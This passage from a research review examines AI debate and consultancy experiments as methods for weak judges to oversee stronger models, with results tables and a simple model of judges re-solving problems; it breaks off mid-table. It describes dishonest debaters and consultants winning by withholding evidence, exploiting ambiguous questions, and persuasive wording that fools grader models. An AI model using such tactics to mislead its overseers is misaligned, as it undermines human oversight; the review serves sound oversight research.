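In the failed consultancies, the consultant won by withholding evidence, as human consultants had in Michael and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4-Turbo was much better at this than GPT-4 had been in the earlier experiment. In the failed debates, the story often contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the correct debater left it out or repeated an earlier quotation instead. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

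The judge's mistakes almost never came from faulty logic. This makes sense for questions about a story, because a judge who sees the right passage can usually tell what it implies. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot reason well enough to use it.

### What Khan and colleagues tried first

Before testing debate with hidden stories, the researchers ran trials in which the judge could see everything. They report in an appendix that debate helped in almost none of them.

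They began with no gap between debaters and judge, using GPT-4 for both on ten benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMLU. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, GPT-4 was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone with the best of several standard prompting methods. GPT-4 already scored above 70% alone on all these tasks, and Valentine thinks reading a debate mostly added noise to its decisions.

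The researchers next tried harder questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case, so they could not help the judge on these questions either. When one model plays every role, the questions have to be hard enough that the judge needs help but easy enough that the debaters can provide it.

Khan and colleagues also tested a capability gap, with GPT-4 debaters and the less able Claude 2 as judge. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debaters' arguments than without them. The researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. With the models available, it was hard to find a judge that was much less able than the debaters but could still make use of their arguments.

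When debaters were assigned a wrong answer to a mathematics or general knowledge question, they often conceded or pointed out the mistakes they had put into their own solutions. Khan and colleagues tried to stop this by rewriting the instructions, but failed. If a debater always gives up when it is wrong, the judge will look perfect, and the experiment will show nothing about a system that is trying to deceive.

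Hiding the story avoided most of these difficulties, because the judge had to rely on the debaters even if it was as capable as they were. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the ratings of good and bad debaters were also further apart, so the researchers could tell more easily whether a change had helped. Long stories contain many passages that seem to support the best decoy, so debaters with the wrong answer could quote them and conceded less often.

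These are good practical reasons, but they mean that the well-known result comes from a setting chosen partly because debate worked there. A commenter on the forum where people discussed the paper made this criticism, objecting that the abstract said debate consistently helps models and people answer questions, when the evidence covered one dataset and judges who differed from the debaters only in what they had read. The commenter thought readers should treat the paper as the discovery of one case in which debate works well. They thought a more natural test would use physics questions with a noticeably weaker model as judge, and compare debate with letting that model solve the problems itself.

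Valentine agreed that researchers needed results from other domains and promised to add the qualification. The revised abstract names the QuALITY task and describes the judges as otherwise as capable as the debaters. But Valentine did not regard the failed trials as strong evidence against debate, because the group had worked on them for only a few weeks and had not trained any debaters. Valentine suggested that once GPT-5 came out, researchers could run debates with nothing hidden and GPT-4 as judge, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 alone. In Valentine's view, it would count against debate if GPT-4 still gained nothing. Later tests without hidden text have had mixed results.

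### Training models to debate

Choosing the best of 16 arguments doesn't change the model. Two other projects trained their debaters, which is closer to how developers might use debate in practice. Both used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to debate using reinforcement learning. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward depended on how strongly a judge model favoured its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers at the same time. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after training. A judge that received the same training but never saw any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading debates better rather than from learning to guess.

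Radhakrishnan averaged these figures over debaters of many strengths, so they show the effect of training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and attributed this to the limits of the models at the time. According to the update, the research started with an information gap because experiments with hidden information were more likely to work with the models then available, although a capability gap was probably closer to the situation overseers would eventually face.

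Arnesen and colleagues did find a link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win two-round debates against itself. They also retrained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, because the ordinary version agreed with even an untrained consultant 72% of the time. Training raised the debater's average win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge also became four percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training did not reward the debaters for accuracy.

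Training consultants made them more convincing but had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The sharp decline that Khan and colleagues saw did not appear with a less agreeable judge, which supports the view that their judge partly caused it. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The consultants' success also carried over less well to GPT-4o, which neither group had trained against.

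Arnesen and colleagues then tested which part of a debate was useful by comparing it with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, with both sets of speeches shown together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

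Seven points of the nine-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer, before either side had replied to the other. The other two points may not have come from the replies either, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions. Yet rebuttal is the part of debate that is supposed to expose flaws in reasoning that the judge would miss. A judge who already has every relevant fact has much less to gain from the other parts of debate.

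## Nine tasks, some with a hidden text and some without

Khan and colleagues ran only a few trials where the judge could see everything, and they mostly used the same model as debater and judge. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested gaps in both information and skill on a much larger scale, with the same debaters throughout. Debate helped most judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When judges saw the same material as the debaters, debate still beat consultancy but gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

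### The tasks, the judges and the rules

Kenton and colleagues turned existing tests into nine sets of questions with two possible answers each, and sampled 128 questions from every set.

| Task | Questions | What the judge cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
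| GPQA | The same kind of science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams in many subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school word problems, with two computer programs as the options | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Each PrOntoQA puzzle lists facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". The two options are chains of reasoning, a correct one and one that Kenton and colleagues made by swapping "is" and "is not". For most of the multiple-choice tests, they kept the correct answer and a random wrong one, so the wrong answer was not always tempting.

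Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater and consultant in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The first three judges were weaker than the debaters, so they faced a capability gap on every task they judged, plus an information gap on the first three tasks in the table. Pro 1.5 faced only the information gap on those three tasks. It was the only judge that could process images, so it alone judged MMMU, where there was no gap of either kind.

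Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. Debaters wrote simultaneously, and for each turn Pro 1.5 wrote four versions and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judge questioned the consultant between rounds, but in debates it only read the finished transcript. In the main experiment, judges answered without writing out any reasoning first.

### Results for each kind of gap

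Debate beat consultancy with and without a hidden text. The comparison with the direct-answer baseline depended on the gap and on the judge:

| Judge | Debate against no help, text hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

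The right-hand column combines the five text-only tasks. On the image questions, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

For tasks with a hidden text, the results extend Khan and colleagues' finding beyond QuALITY and to a different family of models. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the whole text itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak judge should use the information directly if it can.

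Judges needed the hidden text more on some of the three tasks than on others. Unlike the invented stories in QuALITY, BoolQ articles contain facts that a language model may remember. One BoolQ debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the hidden article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater with the wrong answer quoted this line and argued that the cystic duct was therefore part of the common bile duct. A judge that knows some anatomy can reject this argument without the article or the opponent's help. Kenton and colleagues note that such knowledge makes the text less important on BoolQ, and they recommend the task mainly as a quick first check.

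Kenton and colleagues think that only two of the four judges provide much evidence about debate when nothing is hidden. They think Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn anything useful from the arguments. Pro 1.5 is as able as the debaters, so its result is little evidence of how well a weak judge can oversee a strong model. The results for the other two, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0, together suggest that debate has a small benefit or none.

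Setting Pro 1.5 aside is easy to justify, because the design gave it no gap to overcome. The case for setting Gemma 7B aside depends more on its results, but it also gained nothing from debate when the text was hidden and it had far more to learn. This suggests that a judge can be too weak for debate as well as too strong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of code and logic problems with newer models, also found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability.

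The positive result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.037, and a standard correction for comparing four judges would require a value below 0.0125. GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were also about equally good judges, so debate most likely helped both slightly, and 640 questions were too few to measure the gain well. The value of a small gain also depends on how many questions the judge already gets right alone.

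In a talk on the state of debate research, Michael described these results as "a little bit disappointing" and said that the DeepMind group had not got positive results on tasks such as GPQA and MMLU. Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that the evidence for debate would have been strong if judges with debates had clearly outperformed unaided judges on all kinds of task, and perhaps matched the accuracy of judges who read the text. But they point out that developers train chat models largely to answer questions, and choose training methods by how well the resulting models do so. Judging a debate is a less familiar task, so the comparison may favour the direct-answer baseline. In debates, judges also tended to favour an answer for its position more than they did in the other formats, which is consistent with this explanation. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges on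 debates before concluding that debate does not help them.

### The same science questions, with and without an explanation

The tasks with a hidden text differ from the others in subject and difficulty, so the hidden text may not be the only reason for the better results. Kenton and colleagues used the GPQA questions both with and without a hidden text, partly to compare the two directly. In the plain version, the judge and the debaters see only the question and the two answers. In GPQA-extractive, the debaters can also read and quote from an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer.

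They plot the accuracies for each version separately but don't discuss how the two compare, and they test for significance only across groups of tasks. With 128 questions and an accuracy around 60%, the margin of error on a single result is about eight or nine points either way, so only a large difference between the versions would be convincing.

Even a large difference between the two versions would not show the effect of hiding something from the judge, because the judge sees the same thing in both. The direct-answer baseline should also be the same, apart from chance. In the plain version, the debaters have to work out very difficult science for themselves and may get it wrong, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did on the same questions. In GPQA-extractive, an expert has told them the answer and the reasons for it. If judges do better in GPQA-extractive, the cause may simply be that the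 debaters are better informed.

The hidden text is also unusually one-sided, because it explains why the correct answer is correct. Unlike a long story, it gives the dishonest debater little to quote, and the honest debater may be able to quote a sentence that reveals the answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes the questions much simpler, but they found that the questions were still challenging for the models.

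Debaters in GPQA-extractive can also use quotes verified by a checker, while those in the plain version can only make claims that the judge has to assess using its own knowledge. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing superhuman systems would have anything like this checker, so an improvement that came from it might not carry over to that setting.

A cleaner test would add debates in which the judge can also read the explanation. The debaters would be as well informed as in GPQA-extractive, and only what the judge could see would differ. Kenton and colleagues let judges read the explanation only when answering without a debate.

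### Judges who cannot follow the argument

Khan and colleagues found that when the story was hidden from judges, their mistakes almost never came from faulty logic. Kenton and colleagues looked for the causes of mistakes on tasks without a hidden text by reading 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Half of the debates were about PrOntoQA puzzles and half were about TruthfulQA questions.

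In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, and in the other, the honest debater argued badly. The honest debater often correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, as supporters of debate hope will happen, but the judge still chose the wrong answer.

This failure differs from those in the hidden stories, where a better debater could often have prevented the judge's mistake by quoting the right passage. In the logic puzzles, the judge already had the facts and often the rebuttal. A more skilful debater might have explained the flaw more clearly, but the main limit was the judge's ability to recognise a correct objection. The judge was not a weaker model than the debaters, since all three were copies of Pro 1.5. The same model could find a flaw when it had an answer to defend, but fail to recognise it when another copy described it.

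The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited the wrong answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In two more, the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater steer it to only part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one debate, and in the last it would have had to look something up to settle the dispute. The failures show that the cause of the mistakes depends heavily on the task, but a dozen on each task is a small sample, and reading only failures doesn't show how often an objection changed the judge's mind for the better.

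Kenton and colleagues found no consistent benefit from having judges reason step by step before answering, and sometimes it made them less accurate. They suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning then relies on it and disregards the debaters' reasoning, which may be better.

If they are right, tasks with a hidden text mostly don't reveal the problem, because a judge can re-solve a question only when it has all the material. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Kenton and colleagues did not measure how much attention judges paid to the arguments. Showing judges six worked examples made no significant difference.

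### Stronger debaters

Developers would want debate to become more reliable as the debating models improve. To test whether it does, Kenton and colleagues used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0, Pro 1.5, and Pro 1.5 with the best of four arguments. They ran 512 single-round debates between these debaters, with Pro 1.5 as the judge, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

With a hidden text, stronger debaters had higher ratings and the judge was more accurate when they debated. With nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less between debaters. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Kenton and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends more on the debaters when a text is hidden because the judge can't get the information elsewhere. Across all the tasks, they found a smaller and less consistent improvement than Khan and colleagues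 had found on QuALITY, and they doubt that the earlier result applies as strongly to other tasks.

However, the judge in this test was at least as able as any of the debaters. When nothing was hidden, Gemma 7B was arguing about a mathematics problem before a judge that was much better at mathematics, so the quality of its arguments unsurprisingly mattered little. The more relevant case is a weak judge with increasingly strong debaters. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with Pro 1.0 as judge and got somewhat similar results, but three of the five debaters were still weaker than that judge or about as strong.

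Every debater did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was clearest on the tasks without a hidden text. Khan and colleagues had found that the advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues saw a slight trend of this kind on the tasks with a hidden text and no clear trend on the others. Training in honesty may have made the models worse at defending false answers, as with GPT-4 in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

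Two other findings are weak evidence against debate. Choosing the best of four arguments did not make the judge noticeably more accurate than using the first one, and three rounds were no better than one. Kenton and colleagues had hoped best-of-four selection would help, because they treat it as a rough substitute for training debaters to win. They point out that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds to attack each other's arguments more effectively. The theoretical case for debate applies only to fully trained debaters, and these debaters had no training in debate.

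### Consultants who have to defend the wrong answer

Debate's most consistent success in this study was against consultancy, and how much that matters depends on whether consultancy is a reasonable comparison. Kenton and colleagues assigned each consultant the correct answer once and the wrong answer once, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

If the consultant could choose its answer, the same judge would be right as often as Pro 1.5, which is 88% of the time on the questions with a hidden text, 84% on the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% on the image questions.

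When nothing is hidden from the judge, forced advocacy can even be worse than no advice. On the image questions, judges were significantly less accurate with a consultant than alone. Kenton and colleagues also describe consultancy as significantly worse than debate on these questions, but in an appendix they report a difference between the two methods except on these questions. A method can beat this kind of consultancy without helping the judge, as long as it does less harm.

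A consultant assigned a wrong answer is not always persuasive. In one TruthfulQA consultancy, Pro 1.5 had to argue that an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go in 1996, when the official answer was 2016. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program called Handtalk but could not name the opponent, and said that records were hard to find. The judge noticed that the claim had become vaguer and chose 2016. Unlike the judge of a hidden story, it could also draw on prior knowledge of the well-known 2016 match, which the consultant had mentioned.

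The comparison also favoured debate in other ways. Earlier experiments had doubled the consultant's length limit, but Kenton and colleagues did not, so judges could read up to 900 words of argument in a debate and only 450 from a consultant. Their debaters could also choose from four drafts. Neither difference seems likely to explain the whole result, since extra rounds and extra drafts had little effect when the researchers tested them separately.

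### Consultants who choose their answer

Kenton and colleagues also estimated the results of open consultancy without running new sessions. They used the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. For debate, they labelled the debater with that answer the "protagonist" and called the result open debate. This relabelling does not change the debates, so the same debates can be compared with a less artificial kind of consultancy.

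Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy in the open versions. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate when a text was hidden from them. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

But if developers intend to train models on the judge's verdicts, other things matter besides accuracy. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge sided with the protagonist less often overall, and was slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong.

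Two methods with the same accuracy can have very different effects when used for training. Suppose an adviser chooses the correct answer 84% of the time. The first judge believes the adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. The second believes the adviser 80% of the time when the adviser is right and 40% when the adviser is wrong. Both judges are accurate about 77% of the time. Training on the first judge's approval would reward the adviser's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, while training on the second's would push the adviser towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues conclude that open debate is less likely to amplify a model's mistakes.

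Judges were also worse at catching a wrong answer that the consultant had chosen than one it had been told to defend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. Assigned consultancy therefore includes many errors that are easy to spot, while overseers in practice would mostly face the harder ones.

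Fabien Roger originally proposed a more ambitious version in *Open consultancy*. Developers would train the adviser to convince the judge, then take the adviser's chosen answer as final without asking the judge again.

Roger argues that this could be more reliable than a debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose that arguments for the truth score 52 on average and arguments for the falsehood score 50, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who compares one argument for each side will pick the truth only about 53% of the time. An adviser who knows the averages but can't predict the random part will always do best by defending the truth. Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic. One is that putting two arguments side by side doesn't affect how convincing either one is, but supporters of debate expect a large effect.

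A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments replied that they assigned answers at random to measure how much a judge learns from each method, not to propose a way of using AI advice in practice. That learning is harder to measure when the judge can already do well by deferring. The researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer after training. Roger accepted that random assignment made sense for studying how debate works.

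Another commenter argued that open consultancy is a poor safeguard where the false answer is easier to defend. An adviser that wants to mislead can then choose the false answer every time, while assigned consultancy would make it defend the truth half the time. Kenton and colleagues' results can't settle this, because their consultant's choices were the answers Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. The results also don't show whether an adviser trained to convince a weak judge would keep choosing answers it believes, which may depend on whether the judge lacks a text or can't follow a proof.

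## Grade-school mathematics and judges who solve the problem themselves

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. One possible reason is that the judge re-solves the problem, working out the answer alone. This is easiest to study with GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems they used, because many judges can solve them.

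Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems, each with a proof, so that a judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The judges were Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each judge answered without help, with a consultant, and after a debate in which each side spoke once. Seven models, from Llama2-7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, served as debaters, and a tournament between them produced Elo ratings.

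Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat giving the judge no help. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that they had basically replicated the DeepMind results for tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge.

The finding about ratings is hard to interpret because the ratings don't follow the models' general ability. With GPT-4o as judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most persuasive of the seven debaters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last. Panickssery and colleagues saw some evidence that judges favour models similar to themselves: the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama2-7B judge with Llama2-13B. Willingness to bluff may also have mattered, since Khan and colleagues had seen debaters concede when told to defend wrong answers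 in mathematics. If the ratings partly measure similarity to the judge or willingness to bluff, they are weak evidence of what debaters who were better at exposing errors would do.

The capability gap between judge and debaters also varied widely. GPT-4o was about as able as the best debaters and could solve most of the problems alone. Llama2-7B was poor at them and had far more to gain from debate. If debate failed to help it too, then judges solving the problems themselves can't be the whole explanation.

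### How re-solving shrinks the gain from debate

A simple model shows how much re-solving could matter. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment on mathematics.

Suppose every question has two options. The judge solves a share s of the questions alone and guesses on the rest. Debate changes nothing on the questions the judge has solved, and on the others it raises accuracy from 1/2 to d. Then:

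accuracy alone = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

accuracy with debate = s + (1 − s) × d

gain from debate = (1 − s) × (d − 1/2)

Suppose that on questions a judge can't solve itself, it is right 50% of the time without debate and 76% of the time with it. The 76% is the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge after debates about hidden stories. If the judge can't solve any of the questions, debate raises its overall accuracy by 26 percentage points. If it can solve 80% of them, debate raises its overall accuracy by only 5.2 points, even though debate helps just as much on each question the judge can't solve.

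Hiding a text keeps s close to zero, however able the judge is. In an example from outside debate, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*) asked three models, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, to find claims that a source text did not support. Using a more expensive model did not make up for the missing source. The models' balanced accuracy was between 57% and 59% without the source, where 50% is chance, and between 78% and 80% with it.

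The table applies the model to judges of different ability. The last column assumes that the judge also abandons 7% of the answers it had worked out correctly because of the arguments it reads.

| Share solved alone | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with debate | Gain | Gain if 7% of solved questions are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 76% | 26 points | 26 points |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 13 points | 9.5 points |
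| 80% | 90% | 95.2% | 5.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 1.3 points | −5.35 points |

The bottom row is realistic for GSM8K. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 94.9% of 400 GSM8K problems in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026).

Before any such losses, performance gap recovered is the same in every row. If the upper baseline is 100%, the gap is (1 − s) ÷ 2, and debate recovers 2d − 1 of it, or 52%, whatever the value of s. The measure therefore corrects for re-solving in principle. In practice it becomes very imprecise for an able judge, because the gain is divided by a small gap. When s is 80%, the gap is 10 points, so an error of three points in measuring the gain changes the result by 30 percentage points.

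Errors of that size are normal in these experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used 128 questions per task. If an experimenter treats the two conditions as independent samples of 128, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 95.2% is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 128 + 0.952 × 0.048 ÷ 128) ≈ 0.033

A difference must be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, which here means about 6.4 points. The experiment would miss a real gain of 5.2 points almost two times in three. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 400 questions per condition. Comparing each question with itself across the two conditions reduces the standard error to about 2.8 points in this model, but the chance of detecting the gain is still only about 50%. With 128 questions, the experiment would almost always detect the 26-point gain of a judge who solves none of the problems.

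A single easy task could therefore produce a result of "no significant difference" whether debates are useless or very useful whenever the judge needs them.

### Arguments that spoil a correct solution

The last column of the table drops the assumption that a judge always keeps an answer it has worked out. If the arguments talk the judge out of a share t of its correct solutions, the gain becomes:

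gain from debate = (1 − s) × (d − 1/2) − s × t

For a judge who solves 80% of the questions, losing 7% of those correct answers lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, slightly more than debate had added. Debate stops helping this judge once t, the share of correct answers lost, reaches 6.5%. For a judge who solves half the questions, the threshold is 26%. An able judge has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, which could explain why the strongest judges in earlier experiments did worse after reading debates than alone.

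Other research makes it plausible that arguments have this effect. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes adding persuasive wording to incorrect solutions from six mathematical benchmarks. All 14 judges were susceptible and often gave these solutions inflated scores, and the wording still worked when a judge compared two solutions side by side. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges often accept a wrong answer when it comes with fluent reasoning. Strong judges make some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that only looks good can mislead them too. Both studies concern judges who were too generous to wrong solutions, and neither gives a value for t. An experimenter could find t by recording the judge's own answer before and after the debate.

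The model treats every question as either solved or a pure guess, but a judge may be confidently wrong, especially if the experimenter deliberately chose a tempting wrong answer. Before any debate, such a judge scores below 50% on the questions it can't solve, so debate has more room to help.

It also keeps d fixed while s changes. As a judge improves, the questions it still can't solve are increasingly the hard ones, and it may also struggle to follow the arguments about them. The value of 0.76 comes from debates in which the judge could rely on verified quotes, and nothing comparable exists for a step in a calculation. For both reasons, the true d in mathematics may well be lower.

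Solving a problem and listening to a debate can overlap. A critic might say that the second step uses the wrong price, and the judge might then recalculate that step and reach the right answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes 2026 experiments in which it mattered, among other things, whether judges responded to a criticism by checking the answer or accepted it on authority. A judge who checks the answer is re-solving the problem with help, which under the model is neither solving alone nor guessing.

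### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

The value of debate depends on how well a judge can use arguments about a problem it cannot solve. Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers have studied a closely related question, usually without debates.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that models were poor at grading mathematics and reasoning. It proposed having the judge first answer the question independently, then use its own answer as a reference while grading. This can only work well if the judge's answer is usually right.

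Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult business and finance questions, and the researchers added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Judges then saw one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to choose between them, as the judge of a debate must. The judges could reason before answering. They saw each pair in both orders, and each verdict was a majority of five attempts.

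Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They divided the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself. The results for GPT-4o were:

| What GPT-4o saw besides the two responses | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
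| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged questions well when it could answer them itself and poorly when it couldn't. Phi 4, a smaller model, scored 0.67 on the questions it could answer and −0.08 on the rest, no better than guessing. Showing GPT-4o its own answer helped when that answer was right and appeared to hurt when it was wrong.

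GPT-4o graded the same responses well once it had a correct answer to compare them with, as the last row of the table shows. This is evidence that the drop was not due to responses that anyone would find difficult to grade, even though the questions a judge gets wrong are presumably harder in general. Some of the questions also depend on knowing accounting rules, so the experiment mixes a capability gap with a knowledge gap.

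*Variation in Verification* contains the most direct evidence that judges solve the problems themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and they tended to produce their own solution and compare it with the one they were grading. This method fails when the judge's own solution is wrong. On hard problems, the judge's reference answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where the judge rejected a correct solution.

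Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were better graders overall, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was almost linear for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, grading accuracy levelled off at about 65% (chance is 50%), even as the judges' solving ability increased. On hard questions in the other two subjects, grading accuracy hardly improved.

The solver's skill also mattered. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious slips, while strong models build consistently on an early mistake. Overseers who rely on noticing slips will therefore do worse as the systems they oversee improve. An opponent as strong as the solver might find the early mistake,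 but the study did not include opponents.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to solve each problem in GSM8K and, separately, to find the first wrong step in somebody else's solution. GPT-4 found the wrong step for 48.6% of the problems it had solved and 6.6% of those it had not. The figures for GPT-5 were 50.2% and 16.1%.

The contrast is large but should be treated with caution. Both models located the error in under 6% of the flawed GSM8K solutions, and nearly all their successes came from approving error-free solutions. If easier problems were also more likely to come with a correct solution, a judge who approved everything would show the same pattern. Some failures were clerical. In one case, GPT-4 correctly explained why a claim about sines and cosines was wrong but gave the wrong step number.

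Other evidence suggests that judges can grade some work they could not have produced. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very hard mathematics problems and then graded each step of their own solutions. They consistently graded more steps correctly than they had solved correctly. If they had simply approved every step, the two figures would have been equal. The paper concludes that a verifier may not have to be as powerful as the model it checks.

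A recent model can also be better than another at solving problems but worse at finding flaws in them. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems but rejected only 7 of the flawed ones. Across 14 models, the two abilities still had a rank correlation of 0.70.

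Judges also fail to solve the problem themselves in cases where it would help them. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), researchers deleted a necessary step from worked solutions and asked judges whether the answer followed. The judges approved between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest model noticed 4.7% of the deletions, but flagged 29.3% of solutions to which the researchers had added an invented fact. A judge can spot a suspicious claim by reading it, but has to reconstruct the derivation to notice a missing step, which a debater could point out.

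These studies support the solved-or-guessed model as a fair first approximation for problems of medium difficulty, although judges grade somewhat better than chance on problems they can't solve. The studies mostly measure judges' accuracy before they hear any criticism. Measuring how much a good critic can raise that accuracy requires debates.

### Giving the debaters a calculator

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues returned to GSM8K in 2025 but made the judge weak in a different way, by giving a calculator to some of the debaters and not to the judge. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without it.

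This is a capability gap under the definition used here. The calculator provides no information that isn't already in the problem, and a judge with enough skill and patience could get the same result by hand. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest adding web search, which would create an information gap because debaters could find facts the judge doesn't have.

They also changed the measure of success. They objected to judging a method by the judge's accuracy, and instead asked how much an adviser gains by telling the truth. Their *agent score difference* compares the adviser's score when it argues for the right answer with its score when it argues for the wrong one:

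agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the adviser argues for it, and p₂ is the probability it gives to the wrong answer when the adviser argues for that one. They don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference ln p₁ − ln p₂ is about 0.29. For a judge who always believes the adviser, the difference is zero.

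For their results, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, so that the maximum is 2:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.24 |
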